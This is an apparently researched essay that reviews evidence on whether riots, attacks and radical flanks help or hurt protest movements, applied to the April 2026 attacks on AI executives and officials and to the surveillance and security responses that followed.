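Enos and two colleagues found that support for a policy rose after the 1992 Los Angeles riots. On 29 April, a mostly white jury acquitted four white police officers who had been filmed beating Rodney King, a Black man. The riots that followed left 54 people dead and more than 2,300 injured, and did over $1 billion of damage. Californians voted in a primary election about a month later.

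The ballot included two education spending proposals, one for public schools and one for universities, and voters had faced a similar pair in June 1990. Many people associated public schools, but not universities, with the needs of poor Black neighbourhoods. Enos and his colleagues subtracted the change in support for universities between the two elections from the change in support for schools, to remove any general shift in views on education spending. For example, if support for schools had risen from 50% to 53% while support for universities fell from 50% to 48%, the result would be 3 − (−2) = 5 points.

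The actual rise was 4.9 points in the Los Angeles basin, the area within roughly 30 kilometres of where the riot began, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 6.1. The estimated rise was 7.3 points among Black voters and 2.8 among white voters. It was larger closer to the riot and about zero in San Diego, San Francisco and Alameda counties, where people had seen the same television pictures but had no riot nearby.

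The riot seems to have worked mainly by bringing new voters to the polls. In the week after it, 24,587 people in the basin registered to vote, up from 5,579 the week before. Officials had extended the deadline by four days because of the disorder, so some of these people would have registered anyway, but the surge was larger than in comparable elections. The new voters were more likely to be Black, to live near the riot and to register as Democrats. Records from 2005 show that they mostly kept their party and were as likely to vote in 2004 as people who had registered just before the riot. A survey of Black residents under way at the time found no change in their views on education spending.

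This is good evidence that a riot can win votes for its cause, but the gain is narrower than it first appears. The measure is relative, so part of the rise could reflect falling support for universities. For Los Angeles County as a whole, the same calculation gives only 0.3 points. Either voters further out moved in the opposite direction, or the result depends heavily on the choice of boundary. The mechanism also requires a large community that shares the rioters' identity and grievances and includes many people who do not yet vote.

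The results from 1968 and 1992 can both be right. Wasow studied a presidential election in counties that were nearly all white, while Enos and his colleagues studied a local question in a city with a large Black population. They suggest that people who live near a riot may sympathise with the rioters or fear another riot, while people watching from a distance see only a threat. They also suggest that a single riot may attract sympathy while a series of riots provokes backlash. Gould and Klor found a similar pattern in Israel, where people became more willing to make concessions after a few local deaths but less willing after many.

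### What people say in experiments

Researchers can vary the violence in an experiment while keeping everything else the same, which they can't do with real riots. In *Does Violent Protest Backfire?* (2018), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg gave 800 people online a scenario based on recent clashes between white nationalists and anti-racist protesters. According to Stanford News (2018), violence by the anti-racists made people identify with them less and see them as less reasonable. In some cases it even increased support for the white nationalists. Violence by the white nationalists made no difference, because people already thought them extremely unreasonable. A group with a good reputation therefore has more to lose from violence than a group the public already dislikes.

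In the same experiment, Simpson and his colleagues found that people saw violent protesters as less reasonable, which suggests that onlookers may take violence as evidence about the attacker instead of the danger the attacker is protesting. This counts against an argument that some people made online after the firebombing of Altman's house. They said that an attacker's willingness to go to prison shows how serious the danger from AI must be, much as a hunger striker's willingness to starve does.

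People outside the United States also seem to dislike violence. Dahlum's *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance* describes a 2019 experiment with more than 5,000 people in 33 countries, in which a movement got much more support when its tactics were nonviolent than when they were violent. Most people who preferred nonviolence did so because they thought it was morally better, rather than because they thought it worked better. Evidence that an attack had worked might therefore do little to make them approve of it.

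*Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* (Orazani, Tabri and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 studies, 14 of them experiments. Most of the experiments showed people accounts of real or invented protests and asked how much they supported the cause. Nonviolent protest raised support (d = 0.25). Violent protest had no clear effect (d = −0.04, 95% range −0.19 to 0.12).

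The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. It lets researchers combine studies that used different scales. Suppose people rate their support for a cause from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20. An effect of 0.25 is then a rise of 5 points, which would put about 60% of the people who read about the peaceful protest above the comparison group's average. An effect of −0.04 is a fall of less than one point. The range for violence runs from a fall of almost 4 points to a rise of about 2.5.

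That range includes zero, so these experiments do not show that violence reduces support. They show that it probably brings no gain, or at most about half the gain from peaceful protest. A campaign that chooses violence therefore still gives up the 5 points that a peaceful protest would have won. People who say that violence "backfires" often mean only that it does worse than peaceful protest, which is the comparison Dahlum's experiment made. The claim that it does worse than doing nothing needs stronger evidence, such as the falls in support in Barcelona and in the 1968 vote.

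### How far to trust these studies

One critical review of the research on protest admits only natural experiments with real-world outcomes. Its author had given money to PauseAI US in 2024, and states openly a preference for finding that protests work. The review leaves out laboratory experiments, because what people say in a study may not match what they do, and observational studies, because these cannot tell whether a protest won support or existing support produced the protest. Only five studies remain, all of large, nationwide protests in the United States. Four of them used rainfall:

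| Protests | Estimated effect | Does rain on other dates give the same result? |
|---|---|---|
| Earth Day, 1970 (peaceful) | Support for environmental protection up 0.9 points, not statistically significant | No |
| Tea Party, 2009 (peaceful) | Republican vote up 1.6 points | Almost never, in 627 tests |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 (mostly peaceful) | Democratic vote up 2.7 points | Yes, in 6 of 9 tests |
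| Riots of April 1968 | Democratic vote down 5.6 points | No, in two other periods |

The fifth study, of the 2017 Women's March, used several weather measures because rain alone did not predict attendance. The reviewer dropped the Black Lives Matter study from the combined estimate because rain should not affect an election through protests that have not yet happened. The other three studies of peaceful protest gave an average gain of about 1.6 points. To allow for unpublished research, the reviewer added three hypothetical studies that found no effect, which halved the gain to 0.8 points and left it on the edge of statistical significance.

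The reviewer is 90% confident that protests work in certain contexts, which is reasonable for large peaceful protests. The review is a weaker guide to the effects of violence. Its only evidence that violence backfires is Wasow's rainfall result, which the reviewer rates as medium quality, and it does not include the studies of Barcelona or Los Angeles. The reviewer also says they would not have recommended violence whatever the results, so they had little reason to examine its effects closely.

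Some sceptics think the research underestimates how effective violence is, because experiments in which uninvolved people read about a riot cannot measure the effect of intimidation. A feared group may frighten people out of criticising it, or turn their anger against its opponents. This is a fair objection to the laboratory studies, and the Israeli research suggests that fear can make voters more willing to make concessions. It applies much less to Wasow's results, because frightened voters can still vote as they like in a secret ballot, and many of them seem to have voted for law and order in 1968.

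A related objection is that experiments make participants pay attention, whereas a real campaign's main difficulty may be that nobody has heard of it. Wasow's newspaper data partly support this, since violence did win more coverage. But the coverage was about disorder, and a campaign gains little if people remember the attack but not what the campaign wanted.

The sceptics also say that few researchers want to write papers showing that violence works, and few journals want to publish them. There are signs of publication bias. Orazani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.39 in published studies and 0.22 in unpublished ones, though the difference disappeared after they accounted for the kinds of protest involved. But the Los Angeles study, whose findings favoured violence, appeared in the same leading journal as Wasow's, so such papers can be published.

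Other researchers see disruption more favourably. Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues argue in *When Are Social Protests Effective?* that researchers disagree partly because they study different audiences and outcomes. They think conventional peaceful protest is best at getting sympathisers to join in, while disruptive protest can do more to get people who resist a cause to accept policy change. In a set of American experiments with citizens, members of civic groups and public officials, violent protests drew disapproval but also made people more responsive on policy, which fits this view.

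Distinguishing between liking a movement and accepting its demands would help explain how rioters could lose support in Barcelona but gain it in Los Angeles. But Shuman and colleagues count strikes, sit-ins and road blockades as disruptive, as well as riots. They write that violence only "sometimes" has this effect, and they do not suggest that it works better than nonviolent disruption.

### Opinion after the April 2026 attacks

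No published poll or experiment seems to measure how the attacks of April 2026 changed views of AI, AI companies or groups such as PauseAI. General polls taken since then could not settle the question alone, because opinion may have changed for other reasons, such as local fights over data centres. The online comments that cheered the attack on Altman's home show that some people approved, but not how many.

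If a survey about AI was collecting answers on 10 April 2026, a pollster could still fill part of the gap by comparing responses from before and after the firebombing, as Muñoz and Anduiza did in Barcelona. The survey would need separate questions about AI companies, campaign groups and legal limits, because an attack might make people think worse of PauseAI without changing their support for a law, or make them feel sorry for Altman without trusting OpenAI more.

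## Does a violent fringe help or hurt the peaceful majority of a movement?

PauseAI and Stop AI said that the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's house had never been a member, but reporters still asked them about him. Many peaceful movements have been in this position. Sociologists call the influence of a movement's radicals on its moderates, good or bad, a radical flank effect. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who was the first to study these effects systematically, explains in *Radical Flank Effects* that outsiders decide whether a group is radical by judging how legitimate its aims, words and methods are. A group can therefore come to look moderate without changing, if someone more extreme appears beside it.

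A violent fringe can make moderates more appealing by contrast. Legislators may deal with them, and donors may fund them, in the hope of calming things down. But the violence can also hurt moderates by association. Onlookers may decide that everyone who shares the attacker's fears is dangerous, the police may crack down on the whole movement, and people who would have joined a march may stay home. Both effects can happen at once because people react differently, so researchers have tried to measure which is stronger.

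### Money for moderate civil rights groups

Haines tested the idea on the American civil rights movement in *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*. He measured outside income, meaning gifts and grants from individuals, churches, unions, companies, foundations and the government. As radicals became more prominent, the moderate groups' outside income should have fallen if radicals scared donors away, and risen if they made the moderates look attractive.

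*An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) summarises Haines's study of the outside income of seven organisations from 1952 to 1970, ranging from the moderate National Urban League to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957. After 1965, the income of the two most radical groups, SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), generally fell. Haines concluded that white donors had responded to radicalism by funding the moderate alternative.

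Morgan points out that 46% of the income figures are estimates or missing. The seven organisations do not include the Black Muslims or the Black Panthers, although Haines's argument relies on how white people reacted to groups that had abandoned nonviolence. The whole movement's income also rose sharply in the 1960s, so the moderates may have gained simply because civil rights had become a national issue.

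The Ford Foundation, then the world's richest private foundation, provides more direct evidence of donors' motives. Between 1965 and 1970, grants relating to Black Americans rose from 2.5% of its domestic programme spending to 40%, and the National Urban League received by far the most. According to a history published by the Rockefeller Archive Center, uneasy staff tried to strengthen the movement's moderates as riots peaked in 1967. But in August 1966 the foundation's new president had already called racial equality the country's most urgent domestic concern, so the riots of 1967 cannot explain all of the funding.

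The grants also caused an outcry, including over $475,000 given to CORE's Cleveland chapter in 1967, partly to register Black voters. Two years later, the foundation's president had to appear before the House of Representatives. White supremacists called for a boycott of Ford cars, although the foundation was independent of the Ford Motor Company. People that hostile to a cause are unlikely to distinguish between its factions.

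Haines also thought that radicals helped to bring about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which met demands that moderate groups had made for years. He quotes Malcolm X, who said in 1965 that white people might be more willing to listen to Martin Luther King if they realised "what the alternative is". But the Black Panthers formed in 1966, and the Watts riot in Los Angeles began five days after President Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act, so neither could have helped to pass these laws. There had been riots in Birmingham in 1963 and Harlem in 1964, but most radical action before the Voting Rights Act was unarmed protest, such as sit-ins and marches.

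Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, add that money is only a means to an end. A movement can gain donations while losing votes, as Wasow's research on the riots of 1968 suggests.

### Radical methods and radical aims

Radical groups often combine extreme aims with extreme methods, and income figures cannot show whether donors reacted to the aims or the methods. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) separated them in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Each person read about two groups in the same movement. One group's aims and methods were each randomly varied between moderate and radical. The other group was always moderate, and its description was the same for everyone.

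In the animal rights experiment, the radical aim was to end all human use of animals. The radical methods included blocking traffic, pouring blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and in some cases advocating violence against farmers. In the climate experiment, the radical aim was to stop using fossil fuels within a year. The radical activists damaged companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

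Radical methods raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69 to 73 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment. Both gains are about d = 0.14, a little over half the effect that Orazani and colleagues found for peaceful protest. Radical aims did not significantly change support. People who had read about radical methods saw the moderate group as less extreme and identified with it more, which seems to be why they supported it more. Republicans, Democrats and independents all reacted this way.

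The group that used radical methods lost far more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, its support was 3.94 out of 7 when it was peaceful and 2.99 when it was not, a fall about four times as large as the moderate group's rise. Radical methods did not change people's plans to eat less meat, and Simpson and colleagues report neither a gain nor a loss in support for climate policies. An organisation may therefore become more popular without making the law it wants more likely.

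The activists in the descriptions never injured or killed anyone, so these experiments are weak evidence about attacks on people. The design also made participants more likely to contrast the two groups, because they read about them within minutes of each other and nobody told them, as a movement's opponents often do, that the groups were really the same.

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) tested something closer to violence against people. In its British experiment, 485 people read about protests over a university's catering. In one version, a small group verbally and physically harassed people who ignored its petition, and its demonstration left a security guard injured. Support for the larger, peaceful group was 4.12 out of 7 in that version, compared with 3.36 when the small group was also peaceful (d = 0.50). This is the best experimental evidence that violence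 against people can help moderates. However, the injury was a minor part of what participants read, and the dispute was about food at university events.

Their American experiment, with 455 people, used a story about opponents of fracking who rioted, destroyed company property and vandalised the mayor's house. That makes it the nearest parallel to the attacks on the homes of Altman and the Indianapolis councillor Ron Gibson, although the vandals in the story did not try to hurt anyone. The moderate group's overall gain was not statistically significant (d = 0.16). The group gained about half a point among people who sympathised strongly with environmental causes and nothing among those who did not. A gain among sympathisers could bring in volunteers and donations, but a campaign for a law usually also has to win over other people.

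### Armed groups alongside peaceful campaigns

Experiments can measure only a reader's immediate reaction. To see how real movements fared, Chenoweth and Schock checked whether an armed group was active in the same country during each of the 106 nonviolent campaigns in an early version of NAVCO. Some of these groups had emerged from the campaign itself and had killed at least one opponent, while others had no part in the campaign.

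| Armed group at the same time | Campaigns | Full successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 35 (60%) |
| Any | 48 | 22 (46%) |
| Emerged from the campaign | 29 | 12 (41%) |
| Separate from the campaign | 19 | 10 (53%) |

Campaigns with an armed group succeeded about 14 percentage points less often, but chance could explain the gap. The counts imply a 95% range from 33 points worse to 4 points better, which makes a large benefit unlikely but is consistent with serious harm. Chenoweth and Schock also ran ten statistical models with different controls, and in all of them the estimated effect was negative but not significant.

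Chenoweth and Schock found a clearer difference in turnout. In countries of the same size, campaigns with an armed group drew about 50,000 people at their peak, and campaigns without one drew about 100,000. Larger campaigns succeed more often, so an armed group may hurt a campaign by reducing turnout. When Chenoweth and Schock controlled for turnout, the estimated drop in the chance of success associated with an armed group shrank from about 15 percentage points to 3, though they had turnout figures for only 80 campaigns. Causation may also run the other way, because members of a movement with low turnout may be more tempted to take up arms.

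They therefore examined four campaigns in which low turnout could not have produced the armed group, because the group already existed or emerged when turnout was at its peak. Armed groups seem to have hurt the 1988 uprising in Burma and the South African campaign against apartheid from 1952 to 1961, both of which failed. Armed groups had good and bad effects on the successful campaigns in the Philippines (1983–1986) and South Africa (1983–1994). Chenoweth and Schock conclude that large peaceful campaigns often succeed despite armed groups but seldom because of them.

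All 106 campaigns had maximalist goals, so for reform movements Chenoweth and Schock point to older work. William Gamson studied 53 randomly chosen American protest groups from 1800 to 1945 and found that less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when a more militant group had similar interests. Deana Rohlinger found that moderate opponents of abortion could benefit from the extreme rhetoric of more rigid groups, but had to distance themselves when extremists used violence.

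### Why riots need separate treatment

Armed attacks, riots and property damage affect a government in different ways. A gunman shows that one person is willing to kill. A riot shows that hundreds of people are angry, and it can overstretch the police and close a city centre. Sabotage costs the owner money, but the public may never hear of it. Anyone who counts all of these as "violence" may wrongly conclude that assassinations have the same effects as riots.

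*Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (Kadivar and Ketchley, 2018) studies unarmed collective violence, which it defines as two or more civilians harming people or damaging property without guns or explosives. It follows 103 nondemocracies month by month from 1990 to 2004 and tests whether protest made a substantial move towards democracy more likely in the following month. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of riots raised the rate of such moves by about 8%, and the same increase in sabotage and graffiti raised it by 13%. This is evidence that riots need not ruin a movement's chances. But picketing, which is peaceful, raised the rate by 15%, and the effect of violence was no longer statistically significant when the model included both violent and peaceful protest.

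Kadivar and Ketchley use the Egyptian revolution of 2011 to illustrate how riots might help. While crowds occupied Tahrir Square in Cairo, other civilians attacked police stations, which drew officers away from the peaceful protesters. The president resigned, though a military coup reversed the democratic gains in 2013. This mechanism needs large crowds and a police force trying to suppress them. The violence Kadivar and Ketchley study includes a petrol bomb that a group of rioters throws at the police, but not one that a man throws on his own.

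The main cross-national evidence that riots win concessions in democracies comes from *Violence, What is It Good for?* (Onursal, Hobbs and Wright 2023). It uses Mass Mobilization data on 138 countries from 1991 to 2018, and counts a concession each time a government met protesters' demands or agreed to formal talks about them. Each additional violent protest was associated with 5.3% more concessions, which is only about 0.02 more because the average government made 0.35 a year. The association was statistically significant only in democracies and some regimes close to democracy. In a later version, Onursal, Hobbs and Wright (2024) argue that a wave of riots wears down a government's resources and its will to hold out.

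Klein and Regan had used the same database and concluded that violence doesn't work. They looked at the government's response to each protest, while Onursal and colleagues used yearly totals. A year with many protests tends to have more riots and more concessions, even if the riots achieved nothing. The yearly model controls for the number of multi-day and nationwide protests, but not the total number of protests.

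Onursal and colleagues also analysed individual protests and found that the odds of the government repressing a protest instead of ignoring it were 11 to 19 times as high if protesters were violent. The odds of a concession rose significantly only when the protest came between about three and six months after the previous violent one. Their results show at most that repeated riots sometimes win concessions, while bringing much more repression.

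Dasch and colleagues cite further evidence on both sides. After the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, conservatives were more likely to support the protesters' main policy goals if there had been a mix of peaceful and violent protest nearby. But the Green Party won fewer votes in places near environmental sabotage. The sabotage is more like an arson attack on a data centre than the protests were, because both involve a few people damaging property in support of a policy.

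The studies differ in how far they separate kinds of violence:

| Study | What it counts as violent or radical | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chenoweth and Schock | Armed groups only (campaigns without one may still have had riots) | Fall of a government or independence |
| Kadivar and Ketchley | Riots, with sabotage and graffiti counted separately | Moves towards democracy |
| Onursal and colleagues | Anything from broken windows to shooting at the police | Concessions to protesters |
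| Simpson and colleagues | Blockades, property damage, stone-throwing and calls for violence | Support for a moderate group |
| Dasch and colleagues | Harassment and an injury in one experiment, a riot and vandalism in the other | Support for a moderate group |

None of them isolates an attack by one or two people on a named individual, which is what happened in San Francisco and Indianapolis.

### Disruption without violence

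Climate activists have tried to provoke a reaction without hurting anyone. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway for a week. Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the public before and after, and found that support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. These figures appear in the Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest*. The fund pays for disruptive climate protest, so it has an interest in showing that such protest works, but the study itself was published in the journal *Nature Sustainability*. The annual United Nations climate summit took place the same month, so the protest may not explain the whole rise.

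The review also cites a German study by Brehm and Gruhl, who found that people were 1.2% more likely to say they were concerned about climate change in the two weeks after a climate protest. They found no sign that disruptive protests reduced concern in any part of the population.

The fund advises caution about laboratory studies that find a backlash. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports such a backlash in three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Extreme tactics, which included blocking traffic as well as damaging property, reduced support for the cause because people identified less with the movement. This finding conflicts less with the British result than it seems to, because drivers stuck behind a blockade may turn against its organisers and still warm to Friends of the Earth.

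The motorway protesters were not trying to injure anyone, so the British survey is not evidence that violence works. If anything, it weakens the case for violence, because a movement that can make its moderates look reasonable by blocking a road does not need violence to do so. The campaign against AI development already includes both kinds of group, since Stop AI accepts civil disobedience and PauseAI US rejects it.

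The fund's review contains one result in favour of more destructive protest. McAdam and Su studied votes in Congress on the Vietnam War between 1965 and 1973. Disruptive protests, which often involved violence or property damage, made members more likely to vote for peace, but also seemed to slow the pace of voting. Large demonstrations led to more votes on the war, but didn't make the outcomes more favourable to peace. So disorder may sometimes influence how legislators vote, but the study doesn't separate violence from other disruption, and the protests were part of a mass movement against a war.

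### Can the public tell AI groups apart?

Moderates seem most likely to gain from a violent fringe if people can see that the two groups use different methods, if the moderates condemn the violence promptly, and if the public knows which group is which. The methods differ greatly here. PauseAI US lobbies Congress, while prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama of attempted murder. His aims are harder to distinguish from the campaigners' because he too feared human extinction, but Simpson and colleagues found that aims matter less than methods. PauseAI and Stop AI also condemned the attack within days. Simpson and colleagues did not test the effect of condemnation, but they expect it to strengthen the contrast.

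In the experiments, though, the radicals were always a named organisation, so readers had two groups to compare. Moreno-Gama is not known to have belonged to any group, but he had posted in the online forums of PauseAI and Stop AI, so people looking for a group to connect him with would have found only these peaceful ones.

Some prominent commentators made that connection at once. Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advises the White House on AI, wrote that "doomers", a nickname for people who warn of an AI catastrophe, should "take a serious look at what they have helped incite". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* also quotes San Francisco's district attorney, who asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. A RealClearMarkets opinion column, *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails*, went further and said that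 "AI doomers" in general had begun to attack technology companies.

The column also shows that an executive and a protester can give the same warning and be blamed differently when someone acts on it. Wes Martin, who wrote it, thought Moreno-Gama's document closely resembled the language of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has put the chance of things going very badly with AI at 25%. Martin explicitly cleared Amodei of responsibility, but repeated the charge that campaign groups radicalise people.

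Others disputed the link. X users replied to Krishnan that AI executives had themselves warned of disaster. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI, told The Washington Post that it was not appropriate to blame the AI safety community. He added that preventing radicalisation required active, continuing effort.

These statements do not show how ordinary voters reacted, and many voters have probably never heard of PauseAI or Stop AI. Krishnan's view matters more than most, because a movement that wants a national law or a treaty needs White House officials to listen to it. Residents who oppose a data centre may be in a better position, because their councillors probably know some of them personally and can distinguish them from whoever shot at Gibson's house.

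There is little evidence so far about the groups' membership, funding or access to politicians. Neither PauseAI nor Stop AI appears to have published figures that would show a change since April 2026, and no published account seems to mention Holly Elmore of PauseAI US losing any meetings with members of Congress after the attack. The attack may still have hurt the groups in a less visible way, because an attacker who claims the same cause makes a unified message harder to maintain. The Climate Emergency Fund's review describes an experiment in which Belgian politicians read invented news reports about protests and moved towards the protesters' position, most of all when the protest was large and its message unified.

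American charities file yearly accounts, so researchers may eventually be able to repeat Haines's test by comparing PauseAI US's income before and after the firebomb attack. They would face the same difficulty he did, because public worry about AI could raise donations to every group that campaigns against it, even without the attack.

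## How do governments and companies respond to violence?

An attack can reduce public sympathy for peaceful campaigners, and it can also lead governments and companies to respond in ways that harm them. Officials usually start by arresting and prosecuting the attacker. They may then define a new category of threat, monitor people who seem to fit it, and ask for new powers, while companies may hire guards and intelligence staff. Most of the people these later steps affect have done nothing violent.

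Prosecution by itself does little harm to other campaigners. The charges over the firebombing of Sam Altman's house, for example, concern one man. But San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, discussed them at a news conference with the city's police chief and the acting head of the local FBI office (Associated Press, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). She also criticised the way people talk about AI there, linking the crime to speech that is mostly lawful.

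### The "anti-technology extremism" label

On 26 May 2026, WIRED published an article by Daniel Boguslaw, who had obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centres, where federal, state and local police share intelligence. According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*, the agencies were turning their attention to people they called "anti-technology extremists". Android Authority notes that the term seems to be new and does not appear in public FBI or DHS documents.

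A separate category for anti-tech extremism could be useful because, as Mauro Lubrano has pointed out, databases that file an arson at a data centre under "anarchist" or "environmentalist" can hide a pattern. But Tom's Hardware reports that the documents seem to lump together different ideologies, ordinary worries and even online trolling. At least one regional intelligence centre listed photographing a data centre as suspicious, which could apply to a journalist or a neighbour complaining about noise. New York City's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau warned that the upheaval AI may bring in the next five years could lead to unrest, an assessment also described in Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash*.

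*Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) reports that a fusion centre inside Philadelphia's police department searched social media for posts against AI data centres. In a December 2025 bulletin, the centre warned police agencies across the country that extremists were "likely interested" in attacking such sites, but admitted that it had no specific information about any plan in the Philadelphia area. It cited a user who wanted to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme, and references to a fictional anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune*. It also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning speech and protest that the US constitution protects, as an indicator of risk.

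Lawful protest is a poor indicator of violence because so many people protest and so few attack anyone. Suppose a million people criticise AI online and ten of them are planning violence. A screening method that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 10,000 harmless people, so about one flagged person in 1,100 would be dangerous. Real screening is probably much less accurate, and police would still have to find time to check everyone flagged.

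Fusion centres had a reputation for this before AI became an issue. Sledge and Biddle describe earlier warnings about Black Lives Matter protesters and opponents of oil pipelines. In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor, Ed Rendell, apologised after the state's homeland security office hired a private firm that produced alarming reports on advocacy groups, including opponents of fracking.

### Security at AI companies

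Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* quotes Rory Moran, who oversees executive security at the firm United Security, describing "a clear uptick" in demand from technology companies. Five days after the firebombing, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that someone was going to kill a top executive and that he needed to warn somebody, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by The Currency. The encounter ended without violence.

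In September 2026, Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. Anthropic did not answer his questions, but in July it had told The Wall Street Journal that it follows "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to notice escalation early. The Journal found that the company had already been tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported to police. In August, a job advertisement for an intelligence specialist to track threats, paying $180,000 to $230,000 a year, listed "activism" as a threat alongside terrorism and crime. In a 2025 podcast interview, a security manager said that an alert service had given the company an hour's notice that a protest would start early, and that staff had used the time to take a visiting executive to a hotel by another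 route.

These statements support only part of Boguslaw's description. Taking an executive around a protest does not stop anyone from protesting, and the company describes its person-of-interest process as concerning what people do, not what they think of AI. The job advertisement is harder to defend because it treats activism itself as a threat. Anthropic has not said publicly how a lawful critic might get onto its list or off it.

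One police report shows why it is hard to separate threats from harmless speech. According to The San Francisco Standard, Anthropic told police about a man who had written to its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive "in his sights". The man told the newspaper that he was joking. A company that ignored such a message would look reckless if the writer turned out to be serious. But Anthropic, citing its internal policy, refused to show police the messages, so they had little evidence for judging whether he was. A legal expert quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* expects companies to feel more pressure to "over-disclose" as public dislike of them grows.

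Better protection for executives may also move the danger to other people. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) summarises a study in which Yannick Veilleux-Lepage argues that as executives become harder to reach, anger will turn to the local officials who issue building permits for AI projects. The Soufan Center found some of the most threatening language in local disputes over these projects.

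### Arrests and threats at public meetings

Peaceful opponents of AI have had the most success in local government, where the harm done by threats has also been easiest to see. Emporia, a small city in Kansas, had already arrested a person for clapping at a council meeting about a data centre. 404 Media's *City That Arrested Person for Clapping at Data Center Meeting* reports that after city leaders received a wave of death threats, the council moved its meetings online and ended public comment, citing "public safety". As a result of the threats, other residents lost their chance to speak to their council.

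A week after the firebombing, sheriff's deputies in Imperial County, California, arrested a 22-year-old man for allegedly threatening a data centre developer on Facebook. KPBS (2026) reported that the district attorney expected to charge him with a felony and a misdemeanour. Maryland's fusion centre, the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center, then reposted the news on its website. At a county meeting about the developer's project, police arrested another resident for an alleged threat, which he denied, and made several others leave, ArcaMax reported. The county board voted four to one to approve a step the project needed.

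Most arrests at such meetings have nothing to do with threats. Tom's Hardware (2026) cites a count of at least 37 arrests in 2026 for protesting against data centres, mostly of peaceful people who had broken minor rules. On 17 February, seven weeks before someone shot at Ron Gibson's house in Indianapolis, police in Claremore, Oklahoma, arrested a farmer who had spoken for a few seconds beyond his three-minute limit, and the city charged him with trespassing (404 Media, *Farmer Arrested for Speaking Too Long at Datacenter Town Hall*).

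People other than supporters of data centres also receive threats. The Miami Herald quotes a local official who said she could no longer bear the threats. Her board had voted against rezoning farmland for a project, but the dispute ended in a settlement, construction went ahead, and angry residents tried to remove officials from office.

### What followed the attacks and what came earlier

Some of these measures were direct responses to violence or threats, but others began before April 2026 or had a different justification:

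| Measure | Date | Did it follow an attack or threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic uses protest alerts to protect executives | By 2025 | No, a planned protest |
| Philadelphia bulletin on data centres | December 2025 | Unclear |
| Arrest of the farmer in Claremore | February 2026 | No |
| Attempted murder charges in San Francisco | April 2026 | Yes, the firebombing |
| Arrest over Facebook posts in Imperial County | April 2026 | Yes, alleged threats |
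| More guards for technology executives | 2026 | Yes, by security firms' account |
| Emporia ends public comment | 2026 | Yes, death threats |
| Reports on "anti-technology extremism" | Public in May 2026 | Unclear |
| Justice Department warning to protesters | September 2026 | No, alleged foreign influence |

The Philadelphia bulletin came a few weeks after the threat against OpenAI's offices and the arson near Paris in November 2025. A Soufan Center analyst dates the rise in online threats to early 2024, nearly two years before the bulletin. So the monitoring of AI's opponents began before the attacks of April 2026. Those attacks may have made it easier to justify and expand, though the public record doesn't show by how much.

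The table includes no new criminal law. In June, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate opponents of data centres under an existing law on foreign agents, and President Trump said in September that the government could pursue "BAD" actors through existing courts. But new laws often take years. Some of the laws that American animal-rights campaigners faced were passed long after the attacks that prompted them.

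### What harsh repression does to violent groups

If repression crushed violent groups, it would at least give peaceful campaigners some relief from them. Daxecker and Hess (2012), in *Repression Hurts*, tested whether it does. They followed 539 terrorist groups in 85 countries from 1976 to 2006, using Jones and Libicki's list. Of these groups, 322 had ended by 2006:

| How the group ended | Groups | Share |
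|---|---|---|
| It splintered | 106 | 33% |
| The government won | 101 | 31% |
| The sides reached a settlement | 94 | 29% |
| The group won | 21 | 7% |

Daxecker and Hess estimated how repression changes the yearly rate at which terrorist groups end, and let that effect vary with how democratic the country was. They found that repression shortened terrorist campaigns in authoritarian states and prolonged them in democracies. In democracies it also made settlements less likely and victories by the group more likely. To illustrate the effect on duration with invented numbers, suppose groups have a 10% chance of ending each year, and so last ten years on average. If one extra point of repression multiplied that chance by 1.2 in a dictatorship, the average would fall to about eight years. If it multiplied the chance by 0.8 in a democracy, the average would rise to 12.5 years.

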